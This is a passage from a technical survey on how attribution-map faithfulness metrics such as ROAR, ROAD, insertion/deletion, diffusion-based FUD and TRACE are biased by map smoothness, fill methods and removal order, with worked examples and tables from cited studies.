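When the two removal orders favour different maps, the combined score agrees with the order whose scores differ more, even though the formula weights both equally. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that finer attribution maps improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Subtracting deletion from insertion gives 0.305 for the coarser maps and 0.250 for the finer ones, so the combined score favours the coarser maps, as insertion does.

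Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open. Evaluators have to decide what claim about the model to read from the explanation and which comparisons would test it. Showing that a score is reliable doesn't justify those decisions.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) extends SRG from image classification to language models but stops after removing 20% of the input, so its two curves don't cover the matching masks that DiffID's cancellation argument requires. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still runs insertion and deletion tests with two different fills because the scores depend on which fill is used.

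Unlike the 40-setup experiment, the *Where's Waldo?* experiment had known answers to compare its rankings with, and its version of ROAD was close to SRG with ROAD's fill. Its results are therefore better evidence for the combined score than any number of matching rankings, though only for simple shapes on artificial backgrounds.

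## Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAD score

The top pixels of a gradient map are usually specks scattered over the picture, while those of a Grad-CAM map form a few large patches. If a removal test favours patches, blurring a map can improve its score without revealing anything more about the model. Song and colleagues tested whether blurring raises scores in a paper first posted in 2023 and revised for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

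### What blurring cannot add

Suppose we blur an attribution map without looking at the model again. Anyone who has the original map can produce the blurred one, so the blurred map can't contain anything about the model that the original lacks. This is the data processing inequality. If *E* is the attribution method together with the model it explains, *A* the map, *Ã* the processed map and *X* the image, then

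*I*(*E*; *A*|*X*) ≥ *I*(*E*; *Ã*|*X*).

Conditioning on *X* means that we compare the two maps for the same image.

Song and colleagues use a two-pixel counterexample to show that a processed map with no information about the model can get the better ROAR score. In a simple case of that kind, two classes are equally common. Pixel 1 always shows the correct class, so it carries 1 bit of information about the class. Pixel 2 shows the correct class 89% of the time and carries about 0.5 bits. We have a model that reads only one of these pixels, but we don't know which one.

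A faithful map gives a score of 1 to the pixel that the model uses and 0 to the other, so it identifies which of the two models we have, which is 1 bit of information. If we blur the map so strongly that both pixels get the average score, 0.5, the map is the same for both models and carries 0 bits about them. The sorting routine then breaks the tie by taking pixel 1 first.

| Model | Map | Pixel removed | Class information left | Retrained model | Original model |
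|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads pixel 1 | Faithful | 1 | 0.5 bits | 89% | 50% |
| Reads pixel 1 | Blurred | 1 | 0.5 bits | 89% | 50% |
| Reads pixel 2 | Faithful | 2 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Reads pixel 2 | Blurred | 1 | 0.5 bits | 89% | 89% |

In MoRF order, lower accuracy indicates a better map. Averaged over the two models, the retrained networks score 94.5% with the faithful map and 89% with the blurred one, so ROAR ranks the blurred map higher. The original models score 50% and 69.5%, so they correctly rank the faithful map higher. The faithful map does worse under ROAR only because a retrained network can learn to use pixel 1 when pixel 2 is removed.

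An earlier version of the paper wrongly concludes from the inequality that images altered with the processed map can't carry more information about the model than images altered with the original map. A removal test uses only the mask, which discards most of the map, and blurring can change what the mask keeps. Suppose one model's map of five pixels in a row is (5, 4, 0, 0, 0) and another's is (5, 0, 0, 4, 4). Removing the top pixel takes out pixel 1 in both cases, so the mask doesn't distinguish the models. If we first average each score with its neighbours, the top pixel is still pixel 1 for the first model but becomes pixel 5 for the second. The mask now distinguishes the models, even though blurring added no information to the map.

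The theory supports the claim in Song and colleagues' 2026 abstract that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map carries more information about the model. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that blurred masks are worse.

### Random pixels and random blocks

To find out what kind of processing might raise a score, Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore both the image and the model. One removes pixels at random, and the other removes a single rectangle at a random position. They ran both through ROAR on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and measured the retrained networks' accuracy:

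| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random block | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The gap is 43 percentage points when half the picture is missing. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a network can infer much of what scattered holes have removed, but not what was in the middle of a large block.

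ROAR is working correctly here, since removing a block does take away more evidence about the bird. But the result is misleading as a score for the map, because neither map contains any information about the model.

The block is not an entirely neutral control, though. A rectangle that covers half of a picture must be at least half as wide and half as high as the picture, so it always covers the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. Some of the 43 points may therefore come from the block happening to cover the bird. At 10% the block can easily miss the centre, and the gap is still almost 10 points.

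These figures also help explain why scattered removal did more harm than compact removal in Wang and Wang's experiments with a fixed model. On CUB-200, where the networks had been trained on images with the specks, scattered removal did far less harm than removing a block. This suggests that distribution shift, rather than lost evidence, mainly caused the earlier result, although the images and networks were different.

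### Smoothing finished maps

The main experiment applied two filters to finished attribution maps. A max-pooling filter replaces each score with the highest score in the 3 × 3 square around it, which turns a bright speck into a small bright block. A Gaussian filter, here with a standard deviation of one pixel, replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Neither filter uses the image, the model or knowledge of which attribution method produced the map.

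Song and colleagues used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and a ResNet50 on CUB-200. They computed the maps with gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and several related methods, mostly with the scores squared. They removed 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels in MoRF order and averaged the results over five trials.

Under ROAR, both filters generally lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement, and the effect was strongest on CUB-200. Under ROAD, which uses noisy linear imputation, max-pooling lowered mean accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons and Gaussian smoothing in 78. If the filters made no difference, we would expect accuracy to fall in about half the comparisons.

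The 81 comparisons are not independent, because the 50% mask contains the 10% mask and all the maps for a dataset explain the same pictures. The counts also record only the direction of each change, not its size, so the effect is consistent (78 out of 81) but may be too small to change a ranking.

The ROAR results give some evidence of the size of this effect. Song and colleagues measured the roughness of each method's masks by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for a mask made of large patches. For the unfiltered maps, a straight-line fit of accuracy against total variation explained 83% to 96% of the variance in accuracy (*R*²), depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Most of the ROAR ranking could therefore have been predicted from the patchiness of each method's masks alone.

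The methods that produce smoother maps might also be more faithful, so that correlation alone wouldn't prove a bias. The filters are better evidence because they change a map's texture without changing the method that produced it.

Grad-CAM was the exception, as filtering its maps gave inconclusive results under ROAR on all three datasets at every removal level. Song and colleagues attribute this to the maps' low resolution. Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse grid inside the network and then enlarges them. A standard ResNet50 divides a picture 224 pixels wide into seven columns, each 32 pixels across, so a filter three pixels wide changes little except near the edges of a patch. The result roughly fits the idea that blurring helps by making masks more compact, since a map that is already compact should gain almost nothing.

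### Which model did the ROAD runs test?

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* recommends computing ROAD with the original model rather than a retrained one. Song and colleagues don't say clearly whether they did this. They refer to retrained accuracy for both ROAR and ROAD, and their appendix gives training settings for the ROAD runs without stating which network they then tested. Those settings don't show that they retrained the model, because the original classifier needs training too.

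If they retrained, their 81 comparisons show a bias in a hybrid of ROAR's retraining and ROAD's fill, the same hybrid that Park and colleagues criticised, and would apply to ROAD itself only indirectly. The bias may also affect ROAD, because the two versions ranked attribution methods similarly in MoRF order. But that similarity isn't enough to rely on, because in the two-pixel example the blurred map's advantage disappears when we test the original model.

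If these runs used the original model, the result applies directly to ROAD. The fill restores isolated pixels much better than the inside of a large hole, which suggests a cause. Accuracy should therefore fall further for a compact mask than for a scattered one, whichever network we test. This makes a bias in ROAD likely even if these runs don't demonstrate it.

### A blurred map may also be a better map

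The data processing inequality applies to all information about the model, including information that nobody wants from an attribution map. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the fine grain in gradient maps to max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small region and discard the rest. The gradient picks up a checkerboard pattern as it passes back through such a layer, even in an untrained network. This pattern is information about how the network shrinks its images, but it doesn't help us decide whether the network relied on the sheep's fleece or its face. A blur that removes the pattern may therefore leave a map that contains less information but is more useful.

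Blurring can also help because the contributions of neighbouring pixels can nearly cancel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have contributions of +5 and −4.9. The first ranks near the top of the ranking, although together the two contribute only 0.1. Averaging over the neighbourhood moves the pair down, which is right if we want to know which *regions* mattered.

Evidence for this comes from a test that removes no pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four ImageNet pictures of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and computed an attribution map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the picture of that class, so a uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Gaussian smoothing clearly improved the scores of Integrated Gradients on both networks they tried, VGG11 and ResNet18.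 On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with the widest filter scored higher than Grad-CAM, even though Integrated Gradients was applied to the whole network and Grad-CAM only to its last part.

Smoothing helped a simpler method, the gradient multiplied by the input, on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was ResNet18's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network and, they argue, scramble the signs of the contributions. When they added such layers to VGG11, smoothing stopped helping there too. The gain therefore depends on the model, and we can't assume smoothing makes a map more faithful in general.

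They also built a version of the grid in which the other three pictures had no connection to the output, so any attribution outside the right cell was certainly wrong. Smoothing lowered the scores slightly on this version because some attribution spilled over the cell borders. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of this work, reports the same drop. It also found that smoothing a finished map usually located the right picture better than SmoothGrad, which needs many extra runs of the network.

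Much of this may not apply to Song and colleagues' result. Rao and colleagues used filters with standard deviations of up to about 64 pixels on grids 448 pixels wide, while the ROAD experiment used a standard deviation of one pixel. Most of Song and colleagues' maps also contained squared scores, which can't cancel when averaged. For example, squaring turns +5 and −4.9 into 25 and about 24, so the pair stays near the top after averaging. The shape of the mask is probably a better explanation for those maps.

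### Would a difference score remove the advantage?

The ROAD experiment used only MoRF order. DiffID and the symmetric relevance gain also use LeRF order, where high accuracy is good. Blurring makes the lowest-ranked pixels more compact along with the highest-ranked ones. If compact holes remove more evidence, a blurred map should gain in MoRF order and lose in LeRF order, and subtracting one from the other may cancel the effect. Suppose that blurring lowers MoRF accuracy by 10 points:

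| | LeRF accuracy | MoRF accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| After, if LeRF falls equally | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| After, if LeRF doesn't change | 80% | 45% | 35 |
| After, if LeRF rises | 84% | 45% | 39 |

The second row describes exact cancellation, which holds on average for maps of Gaussian-blurred random noise. These maps score zero for the same reason a random ranking does under DiffID. Max-pooled noise is an exception because max-pooling enlarges bright spots and shrinks dark ones, so the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels no longer form similar shapes.

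A map that does contain information is more likely to resemble the third row. Its top pixels lie on the object, where a compact hole removes a lot, and its bottom pixels lie in sky or grass, where a compact hole may remove almost nothing. The advantage in MoRF order then has no matching loss in LeRF order. With a crude fill and the original model, the fourth row is possible as well, because a compact patch of grey in the sky may disturb the network less than hundreds of specks. (The same crude fill would also do less damage in MoRF order, which works against the blurred map.)

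Muzellec and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They filtered the fine detail out of the gradient before computing seven kinds of map for a ResNet50, then scored the maps by insertion minus deletion on 1,280 ImageNet images. They also scored the maps with µFidelity, which replaces random sets of pixels and measures whether the output falls more when the set has higher attribution scores.

| Method | Insertion − deletion, before | After | µFidelity, before | After |
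|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Five of the seven difference scores rose, and SmoothGrad moved from fifth place to first. Filtering the finished maps instead of the gradients also helped, though less. In this second case, which the data processing inequality covers, the filter has no access to the model. Subtraction therefore doesn't stop such a filter from raising the score.

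The gains come partly from selection, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter strength that gave the highest insertion-minus-deletion score for each method and network. They chose it on separate images, so the improvement isn't specific to the 1,280 test images. But if the score is biased toward compact masks, a filter tuned this way will benefit from that bias, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a real improvement in the maps.

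The µFidelity columns hardly change, but they may understate any gain in faithfulness because µFidelity has a bias of its own. When Muzellec and colleagues used it to score random maps, the maps with more fine detail scored higher.

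## Filling removed regions with a diffusion model

ROAD's fill leaves the inside of a large hole blurry, which may be one reason compact masks score so well. A diffusion model can fill the hole with edges and texture instead. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluation score based on this idea, called FUD.

### From noise to a picture

Let *P*(*x*) be the distribution of real pictures, which is high for an *x* that looks like a photograph and low for one that looks like static. Its score, ∇ log *P*(*x*), is the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable. (This has nothing to do with the scores in an attribution map.) A neural network can learn the score by practising on training pictures with added noise. To generate a picture, we start from pure noise and repeat

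*x*ᵗ⁻¹ = *x*ᵗ + *c* ∇ log *P*(*x*ᵗ) + √(2*c*) ε,

where *t* counts down to zero, *c* is a small step size and ε is fresh random noise.

Suppose a picture is a single pixel whose brightness follows a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. The score is then (0.6 − *x*)/0.01. At a brightness of 0.4 the score is 20, so with *c* = 0.001 the pixel moves up by 0.02, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.045. After many steps, the values spread around 0.6 much as real pixels do. Without the noise, every run would end at exactly 0.6. ROAD's fill is close to the noiseless case because it estimates an average. A diffusion model draws one plausible picture at a time, so its fill can stay sharp.

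### From mask to evaluation score

FUD applies this procedure to the removed pixels only:

1. Remove the lowest-ranked pixels according to the attribution map (LeRF order), and replace them with noise: *x*ᵀ = *M* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ ε, where *M* is the mask.
2. Move the picture one step towards real pictures.
3. Overwrite the kept pixels with their original values, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.
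4. Run the original model on the finished picture and record its confidence in the original class, *y*.
5. Repeat at each removal level.

In some of the steps, a second term steers the fill away from the class, so the direction becomes

∇ log *P*(*x*ᵗ) − ∇ log *P*(*y*|*x*ᵗ).

The second gradient comes from the classifier under test and is meant to stop the generator from adding new evidence for *y*. Because a classifier's gradients mean little on an image that is mostly noise, Zhu and colleagues delay this term, but they give three different schedules. In the main text, the term starts after about 5% of the steps, while in an appendix it is used only for the last 5%. In the pseudocode, the order is reversed, and the term is on at the noisy start and off at the end.

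A higher FUD score means that confidence falls more slowly as unimportant pixels disappear. The paper gives no formula for turning the curve into one number, though an AUC would fit the description. It leaves out MoRF order because an image that keeps only unimportant pixels is often uninformative, and because the class term could then dominate the result.

FUD needs no new training if a suitable diffusion model already exists, but generating the fills is slow. With 100 steps per fill, one image took 4.04 seconds on ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier. If that time covers all the removal levels, as stated in an appendix, scoring one attribution method on 1,000 images takes about 67 minutes and scoring eleven takes about 12 hours. According to another passage, each level may take a few seconds, in which case scoring eleven methods at nine levels would take four or five days. Using ten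 steps instead of 100 cut the time per image to 0.40 seconds.

### What the FUD experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in steps of 10%.

They measured distribution shift with an energy detector, which classes an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's raw class scores are low. The table gives the chance that the detector rates a random altered image as less familiar than a random real one, so 0.5 would mean it can't distinguish them. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original.

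| Evaluation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 | 10.5 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 | 18.2 |
| Gevaert and colleagues' test | 0.769 | 0.668 | 23.8 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 | 25.2 |

FUD ranks first in every column, although ROAD is only 0.026 behind on ResNet-50 and takes a small fraction of the computation. But on both measures, as on R-OMS, a fill scores better if it restores the evidence. If the dog has really been removed from a picture, the raw scores may be low for every class, and the detector would then classify the picture as unfamiliar. PSNR is worse in this respect, because a test that removed nothing would get an infinite value.

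With half the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients, FUD's filled-in images had a PSNR of 34.0, which suggests that the generator restores much of what was removed. That PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range over the whole image, or 3% over the removed half. Integrated Gradients scatters its top pixels, so the generator could estimate most of the missing values from their neighbours. Zhu and colleagues present the high PSNR as a strength.

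The rankings changed a great deal. These are six of the eleven methods, all of them based on gradients, with their places in brackets. The last column subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which gives a rough DiffID:

| Method | FUD | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.354 (1) | 0.436 (5) | 0.085 (9) | 0.351 (5) |
| AGI | 0.319 (2) | 0.444 (4) | 0.057 (5) | 0.387 (4) |
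| Integrated Gradients | 0.313 (3) | 0.345 (7) | 0.053 (2) | 0.292 (6) |
| LA | 0.268 (9) | 0.520 (2) | 0.054 (3) | 0.466 (2) |
| ISA | 0.232 (10) | 0.568 (1) | 0.101 (10) | 0.467 (1) |
| FIG | 0.208 (11) | 0.246 (11) | 0.070 (7) | 0.176 (11) |

Across all eleven methods, FUD's rank correlation is −0.02 with insertion and 0.05 with the difference score, even though FUD and insertion both keep the top-ranked pixels. The new ranking does not favor LA and ISA, which Zhu and Jin helped to develop. They did not compare FUD's ranking with ROAD's, and the paper does not mention DiffID.

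We can't tell from the experiment which ranking is right. Zhu and colleagues point out that confidence falls more steadily under FUD than in an ordinary deletion test, for all eleven methods on both classifiers. The curves are better, but a random ranking could also produce a steady fall, and the published scores don't include one.

The FUD scores are also unexpectedly low, with all eleven below the matching insertion scores. A realistic fill should disturb the model less than a blank one, and Blücher and colleagues' tests with a diffusion fill mostly fit that expectation. Different ways of averaging the curve may explain part of the gap, but the class term is the more likely reason, since it changes the picture in whatever way lowers the model's confidence.

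### When the missing evidence returns

Suppose a classifier recognises a breed of dog by its pointed ears alone, and its output for the breed is 0.90 with the ears and 0.10 without them. A good attribution map highlights the ears, so a deletion test removes them. But a good diffusion model will usually redraw the ears based on the rest of the dog, just as ROAD's GAN might have filled in a missing head.

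The quantity that such a fill estimates is the model's average output over all plausible ways of completing the picture:

*v*(*K*) = E[*F*(*x*_K, *X*_R) | *X*_K = *x*_K].

Here *x*_K stands for the kept pixels and *X*_R for the removed ones, which are sampled according to how likely each completion is given the kept pixels. If 95% of plausible completions have pointed ears, the model's average output is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Removing the only feature the model uses has therefore lowered the output by 0.04.

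The test removed the values of the ear pixels, which the generator had no access to, but not what the surrounding pixels imply about them. To remove that as well, we could fill the hole with content chosen independently of the rest of the picture, such as a patch from a random photograph. If 5% of those patches contained pointed ears, the average output would be 0.14. But the picture would be unrealistic, so some of the fall in output might come from distribution shift.

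The first average measures what the ears add to the information already in the rest of the dog, and the second measures how the output responds to the ears themselves. Both are reasonable measures, but the first is misleading here because this model relied on the ears.

With FUD's removal order, the mistake makes bad maps score too well. Suppose one map ranks the ears first and another ranks them last. When the test removes the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels, the first map loses some grass and the output stays at 0.90. The second map loses the ears, but the generator redraws them and the output is 0.86. The gap between the maps is only 0.04, but it would be 0.80 if the fill had actually removed the ears.

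(A single fill is also only one draw from this average. FUD's algorithm produces one picture per mask, which is probably enough for a mean over 1,000 images but makes the result for any one image partly a matter of luck.)

FUD's class term is an attempt to deal with this problem. If it acted throughout and the sampling were exact, each completion's probability would be divided by the model's output for the class, so completions that support the class would become rarer. The result depends on how strongly the term is applied. Strength 1 is the printed formula, and strength 4 divides by the fourth power of the output:

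| Strength of the class term | Fills with pointed ears | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.10 |

At guidance strength 1, the ears return in two out of three fills. At strength 4 they almost never do, but the pictures show a kind of dog that is rare in the training data. The paper lists a guidance scale of 4.0, but for a separate pretrained classifier, and doesn't specify the direction of the guidance.

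The timing of the class term also matters, because a diffusion model usually settles the large shapes in a picture early and the fine detail late. If the class term acts only in the last 5% of the steps, the ears have already formed and it can only change their detail. Changing a picture along a classifier's gradient is also how people make adversarial examples, pictures with changes too slight to notice that still alter a network's output. The model's confidence could therefore fall while the ears are still clearly visible, and the map would be wrongly penalized.

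### Painting in a rival class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, avoid having the generator restore removed features, such as ears, by asking it to paint a different class. They remove the 10% to 50% of the image that the attribution map ranks highest and have Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, fill the hole with the classifier's second choice. The map gets credit if the classifier's answer changes to that class, but not if it changes to any other, such as jigsaw puzzle.

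This requires a generator that can draw the second choice. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 pictures of each ImageNet class and kept only the classes where the classifier recognised at least half of the pictures. That left 661 of the 1,000 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. They stop at 50% removal because with larger holes the generator often just adds a second object. They also average the attribution map over patches 16 pixels wide, because Stable Diffusion fills scattered single pixels poorly.

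The experiments also scored a random ranking. On ResNet-50, the average difference between the attribution methods' scores and the random ranking's, as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best maps' scores, was 0.49 with the diffusion fill, compared with 0.26 for deletion and 0.22 for a mean-colour fill. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, whose top pixels are scattered, came first under the older tests, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad came first under the diffusion test.

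But the random ranking was scattered as well. A generator can fill a compact hole with a convincing cat whether or not the classifier relied on the original content. A random block would therefore have been a harder test, as in Song and colleagues' experiment. Cohen and colleagues also report that 22 people overwhelmingly preferred the maps that scored higher on their metric, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

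### Which pictures the generator has learned from

The average over plausible fills covers only fills that one generator is likely to produce. FUD's generator and both classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which is about as close a match as possible. The drawback of this match is that the fills may represent the training data well but real photographs poorly. If black sheep are rare in ImageNet, for example, the generator might replace the one in Petsiuk and colleagues' photograph with a white one.

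The other risk is that the model invents features, which is partly why the ROAD researchers rejected their GAN. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often edits go wrong. The researchers used a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska, and edited the 44 test images in which it was confident. After they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 images. When they asked for boats instead, 24 of the edits removed the seal without adding a boat. The detector still reported 10 of the 20 plausible boats as seals.

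Those 10 cases may show that the detector confuses boats with seals, or the generator may have drawn boats that resembled the seal's outline. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In another case, two edits looked much the same, but one produced no detection and the other produced a false seal detection with a confidence of 0.45.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainting models by eye and chose Stable Diffusion, which looked the most reliable. LaMa and FLUX.1 often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL's fills were photorealistic but uneven. The team reports detector results only for Stable Diffusion, so we don't know whether a different generator would have changed the result of 36 out of 44. They do warn that the results are sensitive to the generator's settings and the random seed.

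Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, ran the missing check on a related problem. They erased objects from photographs, one at a time, and measured how much the descriptions written by people and by 19 vision-language models changed. Then they remade all 1,306 edited pictures with a GAN instead of a diffusion model. The main conclusions held. Every model still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and the models still gave too much weight to large objects. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but a change of generator would more easily alter a ranking of attribution methods whose scores are 0.01 apart, as several are under FUD.

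Their pictures also show that evidence of an object can extend beyond the object itself. When the first generator removed a television, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind. FUD can't do this because it restores every kept pixel exactly. This protects the retained evidence but also leaves the glow as a hint that a television belongs there.

### A matched random deletion

If a generator puts evidence back or adds effects of its own, one remedy is to run it on a control. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) did this in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* for detectors of crimes and accidents in CCTV footage. These detectors take in features, which are lists of numbers that another network computes from the video, so the experiment uses diffusion to regenerate the features instead of the pictures.

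The diffusion is guided by a graph of who is in the scene, what they do and what results from it. Removing the outcomes and everything that leads to them lowered the benchmark scores of six detectors by 4.23 to 6.78 points out of 100. Removing the same number of graph nodes at random changed the scores by between −1.45 and 1.13 points. The random removal shifted the features about as far, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the drop in scores.

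They then trained a second generator so that its reconstructions without the outcomes would differ from the complete ones. It failed the control, because removing the outcomes hurt only one of the six detectors clearly more than removing random nodes did, and it hurt two clearly less. The detectors seemed to respond to how far the features had moved, not to what was missing. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev conclude that nobody should train a generator to produce the contrast it is supposed to measure. FUD doesn't train its generator this way, but during sampling its class term similarly pushes each fill to lower the confidence of the model under test.

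Their design partly has the same problem. The network that encodes the graph was trained to separate graphs with the outcomes from graphs without them, and when they removed that objective, the two deletions had the same small effect. The graphs also depend on the vision-language model that supplied the training examples. When three such models described the same video, their links between events agreed only slightly better than the links for two different videos of the same kind of crime.

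*ICE* (2026) uses matched random deletions for text and claims that they cancel the effects of distribution shift. For images, a fair control for FUD would need random masks that match the attribution map's masks in how clustered the pixels are, as well as in their number, because scattered pixels are easier to restore than a large hole.

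## How evaluation settings change the ranking of attribution methods

The gradient × input method ranks first of eight attribution methods in one 2024 benchmark, but last of eight in another, on each of six networks and with each of three ways of filling in the removed parts of a picture. Both benchmarks remove parts of a picture in order of attribution and record the effect on the model, so the difference must come from their settings, or from the networks and pictures they used.

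### Searching for the best removal order

The benchmark that ranks gradient × input last is built on TRACE, short for trajectory importance. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) argue that most studies of deletion tests are circular, because they judge the test by how it ranks the same attribution methods it is supposed to judge. The result then depends on which methods the researchers pick. For example, changing the fill has a large effect on the scores of gradient maps but much less on those of Grad-CAM.

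TRACE needs no attribution map. A deletion test uses only the order in which patches disappear, so TRACE looks for the order with the best possible score. A picture cut into 49 patches has about 6 × 10⁶² orders, far too many to try. Even three patches show why the search is hard:

| Patches removed | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

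In MoRF order, a greedy search always removes the patch that lowers the output most, so it starts with A and then takes B, for a total of 0.90. The best order starts with B and then C, for a total of 0.70. (The outputs with no patches or all patches removed are the same for every order.)

The main version of TRACE uses simulated annealing, which accepts some bad moves early on:

1. Start with a random order.
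2. Swap two patches at random and recompute the score.
3. Keep the swap if the score improves. If the score worsens by *d*, keep the swap anyway with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).
4. Reduce *T* by 0.1% and return to step 2, for 5,000 rounds.

When the score is a probability, *T* starts at 0.1, so the search keeps 37% of swaps that worsen the score by 0.1. By the end, *T* is below 0.001 and the search keeps almost none of them. The search takes about 200 seconds per picture, compared with 0.66 seconds for the greedy version.

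The abstract describes the results as guaranteed to be almost optimal, but simulated annealing gives no such guarantee in a fixed number of rounds. The evidence that they are almost optimal comes from comparing them with a bound. To compute it, Wang and Wang find the set that gives the lowest output for each number of removed patches, whether or not these sets fit into a single order. In the example, the bound is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. No order can beat the bound, and none can reach it here because A would have to be restored after being removed. With 16 patches, the gap between the annealed orders and the bound was almost invisible.

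Wang and Wang write that the true optimum is inaccessible, but with 16 patches it isn't. Their bound already requires the model's output for all 65,536 sets of patches. From those outputs, dynamic programming can find the best order exactly, by working out the best route to each set from the best routes to sets with one fewer patch removed. (They also offer a proof that the problem is too hard for any fast exact method. It makes the output depend on the order of the patches, whereas the real output depends only on which patches remain, so the proof has a gap even if its conclusion is right.)

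Their main results use 49 patches, where neither the bound nor the exact method is practical. Increasing the search from 1,000 to 5,000 rounds raised the score from 29.83 to 31.69, so the search had probably not finished.

### What the best order reveals about the test

These are the scores for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet pictures with a zero fill. Each is the LeRF total minus the MoRF total, and dividing by the 49 steps puts it on the same scale as the symmetric relevance gain:

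| Removal order from | Score | Score ÷ 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.21 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 11.52 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 0.33 |
| TRACE, greedy | 27.09 | 0.55 |
| TRACE, annealed | 31.69 | 0.65 |

Grad-CAM has the best score of the eight attribution methods, and the search nearly doubles that score. The search can use up to 480,000 of the model's outputs for each picture, and it keeps anything that raises the score, including accidents in how the network responds to a particular pattern of holes. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Grad-CAM misses half of what the model relies on.

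Some of the search's findings appear to be real. Wang and Wang trained two networks on pictures of birds pasted onto water or land. In one network's training pictures, the background nearly always matched the type of bird. On a test picture, the search kept the coastline longest for that network and the bird's wings longest for the other. We would expect this difference, though it comes from only one picture.

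With only 16 patches, the best MoRF order found by the search highlights meaningful parts of the image, but as the patches get smaller, it looks more like noise. If the test measured only lost evidence, smaller patches should trace the object more finely. The noise suggests that with small patches, the quickest way to lower the model's output is to disrupt the image rather than to remove evidence.

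Wang and Wang point out that every score has some explanation that maximises it, and ask whether that is the explanation we want. If a deletion score defined faithfulness, we could stop developing attribution methods and simply search for the explanation with the best score.

### Fill, patch size and removal order

Wang and Wang studied patch size by removing random patches between 1 and 32 pixels wide, up to about 15% of the image. With a zero fill, the output fell faster for smaller patches, which they attribute to distribution shift. With a blurred fill it fell more slowly, but a blur leaves some of the evidence behind. The gap between the fills shrank as the patches grew, and they conclude that large patches both remove the evidence and limit the shift. The smaller gap may not support this conclusion, because it would also appear if a few large holes hardly lowered the output under either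 fill.

Their full results give better evidence that the fill matters less with large patches. With 32-pixel-wide patches, the eight methods rank in the same order under zero, mean and blurred fills on ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161. On VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, only neighbouring methods swap places. On AlexNet, however, the method that ranks first under one fill ranks fifth under the other two. Two of the methods have identical AlexNet scores under every fill, so those figures may contain an error.

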